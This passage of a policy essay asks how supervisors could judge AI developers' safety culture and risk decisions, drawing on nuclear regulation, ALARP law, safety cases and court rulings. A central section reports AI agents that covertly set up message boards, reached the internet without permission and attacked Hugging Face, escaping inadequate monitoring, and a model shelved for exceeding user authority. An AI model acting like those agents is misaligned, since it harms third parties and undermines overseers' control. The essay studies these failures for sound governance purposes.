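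| Work processes | The organisation plans and controls work so as to keep it safe | Rarely, because "safe" needs a meaning |
| Continuous learning | The organisation looks for ways to improve safety and adopts them | Mostly |
| Environment for raising concerns | Staff can raise concerns without fear of retaliation | Yes |
| Effective safety communication | Communication keeps its focus on safety | Mostly |
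| Respectful work environment | Trust and respect run through the organisation | Yes |
| Questioning attitude | People avoid complacency and challenge existing conditions | Mostly |

A policy statement is not a regulation, so the NRC cannot fine a plant for lacking a questioning attitude. In routine inspections, its inspectors first identify a deficiency in the plant's performance, then ask which cultural weakness contributed most to it. They usually start from an engineering standard or a licence condition, much as bank supervisors start from a loss or a broken limit. So nuclear supervision is a weaker precedent than it seems for judging culture on its own.

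In 2014 the NRC published a common vocabulary for the traits, which added a tenth, decision-making. One attribute of this trait is a conservative bias, under which staff must establish that an action is safe before they proceed. It is not enough that no one has shown the action to be unsafe. Under that rule, the invented case would be decided in the safety team's favor. Anyone who thinks the benefits of AI justify some uncertainty would reject the rule, even though it sounds procedural.

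### Do better scores mean fewer accidents?

If good answers to the five questions make an organisation safer, organisations with better cultures should have fewer accidents. Psychologists have tested this mainly with surveys of "safety climate", staff's shared impression of how seriously their workplace takes safety. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) combined the results of earlier studies and found a correlation of about −0.24 between an organisation's climate and its later injuries, so a better climate went with somewhat fewer injuries. *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Safety Performance* (Clarke, 2006) found a similarly weak correlation with accidents, about −0.22, and a much stronger one with whether staff behaved safely.

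A correlation of −0.24 between survey scores and injuries accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in injuries. If an inspector divides workplaces into a better and a worse half by survey score, and both scores and injuries follow a bell curve, about 58 per cent of the worse half will have more injuries than the typical workplace, compared with 42 per cent of the better half. That difference could justify an extra inspection, but it is too small to support a judgement about any one company.

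Beus and colleagues also found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate (a correlation of about −0.29) slightly better than climate predicted later injuries. People who have just seen a colleague hurt give more negative answers, so a low score may partly reflect an accident that has already happened. *Exploring the Relationship between Safety Culture and Safety Performance in U.S. Nuclear Power Operations* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) reports a survey of staff at nearly every American nuclear plant. The scores correlated with several measures of performance taken at about the same time, but the evidence that they predicted later performance was more tentative.

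Most of this research counts ordinary injuries such as falls and burns, which can decline while the danger of a disaster grows. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had wrongly taken its declining injury rates as a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it judged its safety by counting lost laptops and overdue staff training.

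Surveys have other weaknesses. Employees who are afraid give answers that won't get them into trouble, particularly when they belong to a small team and suspect that their manager could identify them. Critics who have resigned don't fill in the survey, so scores can rise after they leave. A supervisor also couldn't test whether the surveys work for AI developers, because an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of −0.24 at the usual level of statistical significance would require about 134 companies, and only twelve had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025. A supervisor would learn more by following particular warnings through a company, and OpenAI has published enough about one series of warnings to show how.

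### Warnings at OpenAI before July 2026

The weeks before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are a good test of the five questions, though nobody defends the hack itself.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed that an agent was exchanging messages with others on an improvised message board, and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that this did not reach everyone who needed to know. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to agents using the message board. The staff on call decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

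The agents' activity then knocked out an internal service, and on 5 July the security team opened an incident. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for this response did not know the board existed or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Staff repaired the service, which wiped the board as a side effect. The company approved a restart on 7 July, and agents set up a new board the next day.

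The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack only on 20 July. In the meantime, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

A supervisor could draw two conclusions from this without any agreed standard of AI safety. People inside the company knew about the message board on two occasions, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not. The July repair addressed the service that had failed, but not why agents were using it to talk to one another. Someone who thinks fears about AI are exaggerated could accept both findings, because they would also be faults in a company that ran a warehouse.

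It is harder to say whether the staff on call were wrong on 27 June, because that depends on how alarming a competent person should have found the agents' messages before anyone knew what would follow. OpenAI says only that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. A supervisor could ask what the staff wrote down that day and whether they had authority to stop the test, but judging the decision itself would take an expert, or perhaps several with differing views.

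OpenAI's monitoring raises a similar problem. Automated monitors read its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Calling this gap negligent requires a view of how much monitoring such tests needed in early July.

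OpenAI has since paused some training and promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a run. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the evaluation carried on because nobody saw a reason to stop it. A supervisor could check whether staff follow the new rule by examining the next 20 severe alerts. Whether 30 minutes is short enough and which alerts count as severe are technical questions.

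The July incident followed a similar one earlier in the year, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site as a message board and OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). Experts haven't agreed on which incidents developers should disclose, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had a duty to tell the public. But a supervisor could ask what OpenAI changed after the wiki incident and who approved the changes. If it changed little, that would be evidence about its safety culture, whatever its duty to disclose.

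### What the outside investigators could not examine

Almost everything known about how OpenAI's managers handled the warnings comes from OpenAI. But the company did let two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises. They published their findings on the same day as the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,300 records of agents at work and conversations with nine researchers. The three took no payment for the work.

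Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour but left out the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. A supervisor can learn a great deal from their account about why agents joined the attack, but very little about why people did not stop the test.

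METR has called for wider inquiries in which outside researchers would look for the causes in a model's training and judge whether the planned countermeasures would work, according to The Decoder, a news site on AI. Answering these technical questions would be valuable, but it would not show who had ignored a warning. An inquiry into culture would need the messages between the May team, the staff on call and the leaders who approved the restart.

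### A model held back

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised.

This looks like the opposite of what happened in June. Test results apparently reached people with the power to stop a release, who acted on them at a commercial cost. Still, the public doesn't know who raised the problem, whether anybody argued for releasing the model, or when managers wrote down their reasons. The company was also under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, so it may have acted from fear of another scandal. Internal records could show whether it had become better at listening or was just worried about publicity for a few months.

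Judging whether the decision was right would require a standard for how often a model may exceed its authority. A supervisor who judges only the process should not give OpenAI extra credit for caution, because its managers would deserve the same mark if they had considered the same results, answered the objections and released the model.

### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing its intellectual property. Korbak, who had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, says that OpenAI told him it had dismissed him because of how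 he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.

Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to it for her work and had been unable to get that access removed. All three researchers consider the stated reasons a pretext. Korbak believes he was fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, as he wrote in a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

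OpenAI denies this. It says the three broke its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company adds that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also says it agrees with the researchers' recommendations and is finalising contracts with outside assessors.

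The public cannot tell which account is true, but a supervisor with access to the files might be able to. The supervisor would read the internal investigation, check whether its date fits the company's explanation, and find out whether OpenAI had dismissed other people for similar breaches. The company's explanation would look weak if staff who had shared comparable information with a commercial partner kept their jobs, and the researchers' account would look weak if they had repeatedly ignored clear written warnings. The supervisor would not need to decide whether Korbak was right about monitoring.

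Even a fair dismissal can frighten other staff if nobody explains it. The dismissed researchers wrote to OpenAI's leaders that news of their departure had made former colleagues afraid, though the researchers are hardly neutral witnesses. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that people still at OpenAI had not commented at all. They may have been frightened, or they may have thought the company was right and not wanted to discuss former colleagues. A supervisor would have to interview them in private to find out. Wijk and colleagues found OpenAI's researchers open and helpful in August. If the next investigators found the same staff guarded, that would be better evidence of fear than anything the company or the dismissed researchers have published.

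An agreed standard matters for judging the alleged breach itself. Companies need secrecy to protect their models from theft, but outside evaluators need information that companies would rather keep private. Someone who expects a leak to help people build weapons will judge a small lapse more harshly than someone who worries more about dangers hidden inside the company.

### Careful steps towards a disaster

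The main objection to judging the process is that a good process can lead to a terrible decision. Managers at one company could hear every warning, answer every objection in writing and still release a model that helps someone kill thousands of people. The head of another, small company could cancel a dangerous release after a five-minute conversation that nobody recorded. A supervisor using the five questions would give the first company the higher mark.

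Companies would also learn what supervisors look for. Bank supervisors have seen a similar problem in their own agencies. One speaker quoted by Starling Insights says that after a crisis, supervisors retreat to checklists because reviewers ask them whether they followed procedure. Another says that people who only tick boxes can never be wrong, even if things go badly. An AI developer could likewise fill its minutes with recorded dissent to protect itself from criticism.

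The best-known study of this problem is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, which draws on interviews and on records from NASA, the US space agency. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets failed in the cold. Vaughan argues that NASA's managers had largely followed the safety rules, though many people had concluded that they broke them to keep to a schedule.

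The designers of the space shuttle's booster joints had expected hot gas never to damage the O-rings that sealed them. When an O-ring came back eroded from a flight in 1981, engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the joint had enough safety margin, and classified the risk as acceptable through the formal review process. When later flights caused more damage, engineers could compare it with what they had already accepted, and each safe return seemed to confirm their analysis. Diane Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. No single step had looked reckless to the people who took it, but by 1986 NASA was routinely accepting damage that the designers had considered unacceptable.

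On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 °C). NASA managers challenged their data, which were thin. The company's managers then conferred privately and withdrew the advice. The senior officials who gave final approval never heard about the dispute, so a supervisor asking whether warnings reached the people who decide would have found a serious fault that night. But Vaughan argues that even the managers who did not pass on the dispute were following NASA's reporting rules. A supervisor who examined the reviews from the previous four years would have seen documented anomalies, written analysis and formal approval, which is roughly what earns a good rating on the five questions.

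An AI developer could drift in the same way. Suppose its staff see agents exchanging messages, check that nothing bad has happened and let the test continue. The next time it happens, they treat it as a known issue. OpenAI's decision on 27 June could have been a step in such a drift or an isolated misjudgement, and the published reports don't show which.

### What is left of neutrality

Defenders of the approach can answer part of the objection by adding a sixth question about whether the company compares each risk it accepts with what it originally expected. At NASA, a list with "no damage" at the top and each accepted level of damage below it would have shown the change on one page. A supervisor could have pointed to the trend without knowing how much erosion was safe, and asked management to restore the original limit or justify a new one. The question still requires some technical understanding,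 because it works only if the company notices and lists the right anomalies.

A process also shapes many decisions, and the supervisor cares about all of them. The head of the small company who cancelled the release may have had good judgement or good luck, and without a record neither the supervisor nor the company can tell which. The company's next decision may be a bad one. This is a good argument for judging the process, but research on safety climate suggests that a good process improves the odds of a good decision only modestly. Gomez and colleagues recommend combining audits of governance with audits of models and systems, partly because oversight that looks good on paper can become disconnected from the technical danger.

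Defenders of this approach can claim to be neutral about whose forecast of catastrophe is right and how much risk society should accept, but choosing what counts as a warning is not neutral. An expert who sees AI as a tool may file an agent's odd message as a software bug, while one who fears that AI will escape control may want to stop the test. The supervisor must also decide how good an answer to an objection has to be. The supervisor can reasonably require managers to respond to the specific point instead of just noting it, but how much evidence they need depends on how serious the danger is. Procedures also take time, which someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will consider wasted.

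A supervisor can rely more on bad answers than on good ones. If leaders did not know about a warning, or punished the person who gave it, the company has a fault whichever experts are right about its models. If everything went smoothly, this shows that the company could recognise a danger and respond, but not that its decision was safe.

In the invented case, the developer does well on several questions. The safety team's request reached management, and management recorded its reasons before anyone knew that no harm would follow. The supervisor would next ask whether those reasons answered the request. If the safety team warned that the unfinished tests might show the model could help with biological weapons, and management's memo gave only the fixed launch date as a reason, management had recorded the objection without answering it, and experts on both sides could accept that criticism.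 The supervisor would also check whether the company had left more and more tests unfinished over its last few releases. If the memo addressed the danger, the safety team had kept its jobs and influence, and testing had not shrunk, the supervisor would have no complaint about the process but would still not know whether the company should have waited.

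## Requiring the developer to show that its risk is acceptable

When a supervisor cannot tell whether a company's decision was safe, British safety law requires the company to justify the risk it creates. The company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and, if the matter goes to court, prove that it did enough.

### As low as reasonably practicable

The rule goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about the death of a miner. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can omit a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, explained how it applies this rule. As of 2025, HSE was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but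 did not intend to change the principles.

An operator starts with relevant good practice, HSE's term for risk controls that it accepts as satisfying the law. Good practice can come from official codes, standards bodies such as ISO, or guidance agreed by an industry. Where it exists, the operator must follow it or do something at least as effective, whatever the operator's own estimate of the risk. A factory owner, for example, cannot leave the guard off a machine just because it has never injured anyone. Operators of most workplaces therefore don't have to argue about how likely an accident is.

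Where there is no established good practice, or HSE considers it inadequate, the operator argues from first principles. It works out what could go wrong, lists the safeguards that would reduce the danger, and adopts each one unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. It must therefore adopt a safeguard even if the cost slightly exceeds the benefit.

Frontier AI has very little relevant good practice, although the experts broadly support testing models for dangerous capabilities, and a regulator could build on that. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Under the British approach, the body's standards would count as good practice only once the regulator had accepted them. Until then, developers would have to justify most of their decisions from first principles.

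### Three types of decision

The offshore oil industry often faces hazards that its codes don't fully cover. Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014) sorts decisions into types A, B and C by how new the activity is, how uncertain the risk is, and how much outsiders object. The last column of the table lists possible counterparts in AI.

| Type | Typical signs | How the operator decides | Possible AI counterpart |
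|---|---|---|---|
| A | Normal business, well-understood risk, clear good practice | Follows good practice | Protecting staff accounts from password theft |
| B | New to the organisation, some uncertainty, several accepted options | Meets good practice and assesses the risk in detail | Giving an existing model access to a new tool |
| C | Unproven technology, unproven ways of assessing it, no consensus among experts | Meets good practice, assesses the risk, and makes cautious assumptions where the assessment is uncertain | Releasing a model with new dangerous capabilities |

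Oil & Gas UK illustrates type B with a company that wants to connect a new well to a platform eight kilometres away. The company must decide whether to fit a seabed valve that would cut off the flow if the pipe broke near the platform. Some North Sea pipelines have such a valve and others don't, so the company can't decide by following good practice alone. Analysts calculate that flames from a broken pipe could reach the crew's refuge and the lifeboats. They use the historical failure rate of similar pipes to estimate how often this would happen, and conclude that the valve is worth its cost.

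An AI developer could copy most of this procedure, but it has no historical failure rate to use. A frontier release also has nearly every sign of type C, including the lack of consensus among experts.

For type C, the operator must take a precautionary approach. It must plan for the worst case that could realistically happen, but it can ignore hypothetical hazards for which there is no evidence. It may have to adopt a safeguard even if the cost looks grossly disproportionate, because its estimate of the benefit is too uncertain to justify leaving the safeguard out.

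Two experts who put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million may still agree that it could happen, and a precautionary rule requires only that agreement. HSE applies the rule when evidence or a "plausible causal hypothesis" gives good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, and nobody can assess the risk with enough confidence. Since July 2026, an AI agent escaping from a test and attacking another company has no longer been a hypothetical hazard. Experts would still disagree about whether it is plausible that an AI could pursue its own goals and wipe out humanity.

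HSE accepts that planning for worst cases can exaggerate risks and lead to precautions that cost far more than they are worth. Oil & Gas UK partly answers this objection by making the degree of caution depend on how uncertain the assessment is and how bad the harm could be. A possible mass killing would therefore justify a much longer delay than a possible loss of data.

Two other rules in the offshore guide would be useful to an AI supervisor. If several methods of analysis give different answers, the operator must not weight them to produce a final answer. It should re-examine the assumptions behind each method and be cautious if uncertainty remains.

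The other rule forbids "reverse ALARP", in which an operator argues that repairing or reinstating an existing safeguard would cost more than it is worth. The safeguard counts as good practice because the operator once installed it, unless the hazard has gone. By analogy, a developer that used to test models for eight weeks and now wants to test for two would have to show that the danger had changed, and could not justify the cut by citing pressure from a competitor.

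### How the probability decides the verdict

Suppose a failure would kill 1,000 people, and a safeguard costing £1 million a year would remove the risk. If the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000 a year, the safeguard prevents an average of 0.1 deaths a year. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends evidence-based values for preventing a death. This example assumes £2 million per death, which makes the safeguard worth £200,000 a year, so it costs five times its benefit. If the chance of failure is 1 in a million a year, the safeguard costs 500 times its benefit.

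| Chance of failure in a year | Average deaths prevented a year | Value of the safeguard a year | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | £2,000,000 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | £200,000 | 5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | £20,000 | 50 |
| 1 in a million | 0.001 | £2,000 | 500 |

HSE has no formula for when a disproportion becomes gross, and its inspectors judge each case separately. They do have rules of thumb, which HSE's nuclear inspectors took from evidence to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. A company may have to spend up to three times the benefit to protect workers. To protect the public, the figure is twice the benefit for low risks and ten times for high ones.

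At 1 in 10,000, the example's ratio of five falls between the two figures for risks to the public, so the company must install the safeguard only if the inspector considers the risk high. At 1 in a million, the ratio far exceeds all the rules of thumb, so the company can do without the safeguard.

The choice between a factor of two and a factor of ten matters less than the estimated chance of failure. The company must install the safeguard if that chance is above 1 in 4,000 with a factor of two, or above 1 in 20,000 with a factor of ten. These cut-offs differ fivefold, whereas expert estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe can differ a hundredfold or more. The size of the disaster matters as much as its probability. If the failure could kill a million people, a chance of 1 in a million would make the safeguard worth £2 million a year, twice its cost.

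HSE wants operators to test cost-benefit calculations by varying the uncertain numbers, and trusts a result more if it still holds. This result would not hold across the full range of expert estimates. HSE also doesn't accept a cost-benefit calculation as the only argument for omitting a safeguard. The calculation still helps a supervisor by replacing a vague dispute about whether a model is safe with a narrower one, such as whether the chance of disaster is above or below 1 in 20,000.

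### Limits that benefits cannot override

HSE treats a risk above a certain level as unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. A limit of this kind is a risk threshold, a stated probability and severity of harm above which an activity is not acceptable. HSE calls a risk below a much lower level broadly acceptable and rarely asks for further action to reduce it. Between the two levels, a risk is tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable. HSE stresses that "tolerable" means society is willing to live with a risk for the sake of its benefits, and that some people may still object to it.

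HSE puts the upper limit at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. It calls a risk of 1 in a million broadly acceptable. These limits apply to the risk each individual faces, so they would hardly ever stop an AI model. If 1,000 people live beside a chemical plant and face a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of dying in the same explosion, each of them is at the public limit. If a model has the same chance of helping somebody kill 1,000 people anywhere in Britain, the risk is spread over about 70 million people. Each person's chance of dying is then around 1 in 700 million a year, far below HSE's broadly acceptable level.

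HSE therefore has a separate criterion for disasters at major industrial sites. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed the risk there, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit other hazards, such as burst dams.

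At HSE's limit, an accident that kills exactly 50 people causes an average of one death every hundred years. A simple way to extend the limit to larger disasters is to keep that average constant, which gives 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 1,000. In the worked example, a chance of 1 in 10,000 would be ten times this limit, so the company would have to reduce the risk or stop, while a chance of 1 in a million would be a tenth of the limit.

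Oil & Gas UK adds that the gap between an estimate and the limit must be much larger than the uncertainty in the estimate. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100, it would have to be well below 1 in 10 million to meet a limit of 1 in 100,000. No developer can show that the risk is this low for a danger that experts consider plausible.

Most developers instead set thresholds for what a model can do, which are easier to test but don't state how much risk is acceptable. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers agree on shared limits of this kind and show that their safeguards are sufficient before exceeding them. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well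 a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code, and OpenAI left open how anybody would enforce the limits. The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, as British law does, but somebody would still have to judge what counts as sufficient.

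### Safety cases

In Britain, operators of the most hazardous installations justify their risks in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. After the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the government required a safety case for every offshore installation.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) proposed four kinds of argument that an AI developer could make. The developer could argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that its control measures would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of AI advisers that had earned its trust.

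Suppose a developer's main claim is that a new model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. The developer could support this claim with test results showing that beginners do no better with the model than without it. If the tests show that the model does help, the developer could argue instead that its filters block dangerous requests, and would need evidence from people who had tried to get around them. Writing the argument down exposes its weak points, because a reader can see which claims depend on which tests and which tests nobody has done.

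A safety case does not establish how safe a model has to be. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. The definition is reasonable, but people who disagree about what risk is acceptable will also disagree about whether a safety case has succeeded.

### OpenAI's guidelines and their critics

OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases on 28 September 2026, the day news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation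 or nuclear power.

The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating procedures and incident investigation, but not the use of a model inside the company or its release to the public. Developers should monitor agents live and keep records of what they do in a form that nobody can alter, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Several senior managers should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家). The managers responsible for the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

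Thezvi thinks OpenAI would be far ahead of today's practice if it did all this, but that it still would not have a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of thezvi's worries is that the guidelines list dangers one by one, so a developer could deal with every item and still miss a danger that nobody had thought of. Thezvi also wants developers to treat a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stops it.

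In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), safety assurance specialists at the University of York, find significant limitations in the safety cases that AI alignment researchers have developed. A contributor to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argues in *openai has already ended an internal pause* that companies should publish their criteria before they decide whether a safeguard is adequate. The contributor found almost no literature on what makes a safeguard adequate.

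By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). An internal safety group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims that resemble the parts of a safety case: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that hard tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had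 promised.

### When the paperwork assumes the conclusion

A safety case can be worse than useless if its writers already believe the system is safe. On 2 September 2006 a British Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot-air pipe. The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently produced most of a safety case meant to find such dangers.

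*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave's report on the loss, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the fleet had flown successfully for about 30 years. Preparing the safety case became a form-filling exercise. BAE Systems left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and more than 30 per cent unclassified, and the independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, approved the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the deaths. He recommended renaming it a "risk case" so that writers would look for danger rather than try to prove safety.

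An AI developer that cites its earlier releases as evidence that its next model is safe is repeating the Nimrod team's mistake. A supervisor could check for this by asking the writers of the safety case what result would have changed its conclusion. If they cannot name one, they probably started with the conclusion. The supervisor could also compare drafts to see whether the company used the case to make decisions, for example by delaying a run or adding a safeguard because of something it found while writing. If every draft reached the same conclusion and only the wording improved, the company probably did not use the case that way.

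The supervisor should also ask who wrote the safety case and whether the engineers recognise the system it describes, because a consultant can write a polished argument that the company's own staff have never read. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by providing for dissent through pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. Linking the safety case to managers' performance reviews is riskier, since it encourages managers to investigate problems but also to understate them.

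Outside review of a safety case helps only if the reviewer is independent and has something to compare the case with. Edge Case, an engineering firm, reviewed the safety case of Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in the United States. Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, though Aurora says he played no part in the review. Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* reports that Edge Case compared the documents with several published standards for vehicle safety. Reviewers of an AI developer's safety case would have much less to compare it with.

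### Why no method can set the level without values

*Acceptable Risk* (1981), by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, examines three main ways of deciding how safe is safe enough: relying on the judgement of professionals, using the risks people already live with as a guide, and formal analysis, such as weighing costs against benefits. British safety law uses all three. Professionals write much of the good practice, HSE based its limit for disasters on a risk that ministers had already tolerated, and operators calculate what a safeguard is worth.

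Each method includes value judgements, even when it looks technical. Engineers who write a code decide how much danger other people should face. Basing a limit on existing risks assumes that people chose those risks, though they may have had no alternative or not known about them. The calculation in the worked example values a life at £2 million and counts 1,000 deaths in one disaster the same as 1,000 separate deaths. It also ignores whether the victims agreed to the risk. HSE acknowledges that its limits reflect the values of the people it consulted. It also says that there are no agreed weights for comparing, for example, the death of a child with that of an old person, or present harm with irreversible harm to future generations.

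Fischhoff and colleagues also argue that people choose between options, each with its own risks, costs and benefits, rather than accepting risks as such. A patient may take a drug with dangerous side effects when nothing else works, and refuse it once a safer drug becomes available, even though the first drug is as dangerous as before. Whether a model's risk is acceptable therefore depends partly on what else the developer could have done, such as testing for longer.

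Who should bear the burden of proof also depends on values. When the evidence is unclear, a release is delayed if the developer must show that its model is safe enough, but can go ahead if a regulator must show that the model is too dangerous. Someone who thinks that AI will save millions of lives may reasonably prefer to put the burden on the regulator.

### The refused delay when the developer must justify it

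In the invented case, the supervisor would ask the developer to show that waiting six weeks would have cost grossly more than the unfinished tests were worth. Suppose the delay would have cost £100 million, and the tests might have prevented a disaster that would kill 100,000 people. At £2 million a life and HSE's highest factor of ten, the developer could refuse to wait only if the tests would have prevented fewer than five deaths on average, which means a chance of less than 1 in 20,000 of preventing the disaster. Experts who think the chance is higher would have waited, and the others would have released the model. But an even split among experts is a sign of a type C decision, so the developer would have had to make cautious assumptions, and would probably have had to wait if the danger was plausible. Management's recorded reasons might still have justified the release if they showed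 that another safeguard covered the same danger. If they mentioned only the launch date, the developer would have failed to justify its risk, even though no harm followed. This standard can therefore settle the case when experts are evenly divided, but only because the law already places the burden of doubt on the company.

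## How courts judge a practice on which respectable experts differ

British safety law settles doubtful cases by making the company prove that it did enough, whereas in an ordinary negligence case the injured person has to prove that somebody was careless. Judges have long had to decide negligence cases, usually about doctors, in which respectable experts gave evidence on both sides. Their rules could let a supervisor of AI developers criticise some contested decisions without choosing between the experts.

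### A responsible body of opinion

In August 1954 a doctor at Friern Hospital in London gave John Bolam, a salesman with depression, electroconvulsive therapy, which passes a current through the brain to cause a fit. The doctor used no muscle relaxant, and staff did little to hold Bolam down. The fit drove the tops of both thigh bones through his pelvis.

Bolam sued. The judge's direction to the jury in *Bolam Versus Friern Hospital Management Committee* (Queen's Bench Division, 1957) describes how far doctors disagreed about the treatment. Some used relaxants, some used restraining sheets and some held patients by hand. Relaxants would have almost removed the risk of a fracture, which the hospital's consultant put at 1 in 10,000, but the anaesthetic given with them carried a small risk of death. A psychiatrist who gave evidence for Bolam called the lack of restraint "foolhardy", according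 to *A responsible body of medical men* (2021), an article by MDDUS, which defends doctors against claims.

The judge told the jurors that they did not have to decide which practice was better. A doctor was not negligent if "a responsible body of medical men" with the relevant skill approved of what he did, even if other doctors disagreed. But a doctor could not keep using an old technique after practically all informed opinion had turned against it. The jurors also had to judge the treatment by what doctors knew in 1954, not through "1957 spectacles". They found for the hospital.

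In 1984 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the rule in *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*. Two consultants thought that a patient probably had tuberculosis but might have Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. They did an exploratory operation without waiting for the result of a tuberculosis test, and the operation damaged a nerve to her vocal cords. She turned out to have tuberculosis. The case resembles a dispute over unfinished tests. The trial judge preferred the expert who would have waited, but the Lords held that preferring one respectable body of opinion to another does not prove negligence (Sooriakumaran 2008, a surgeon's review for hospital doctors).

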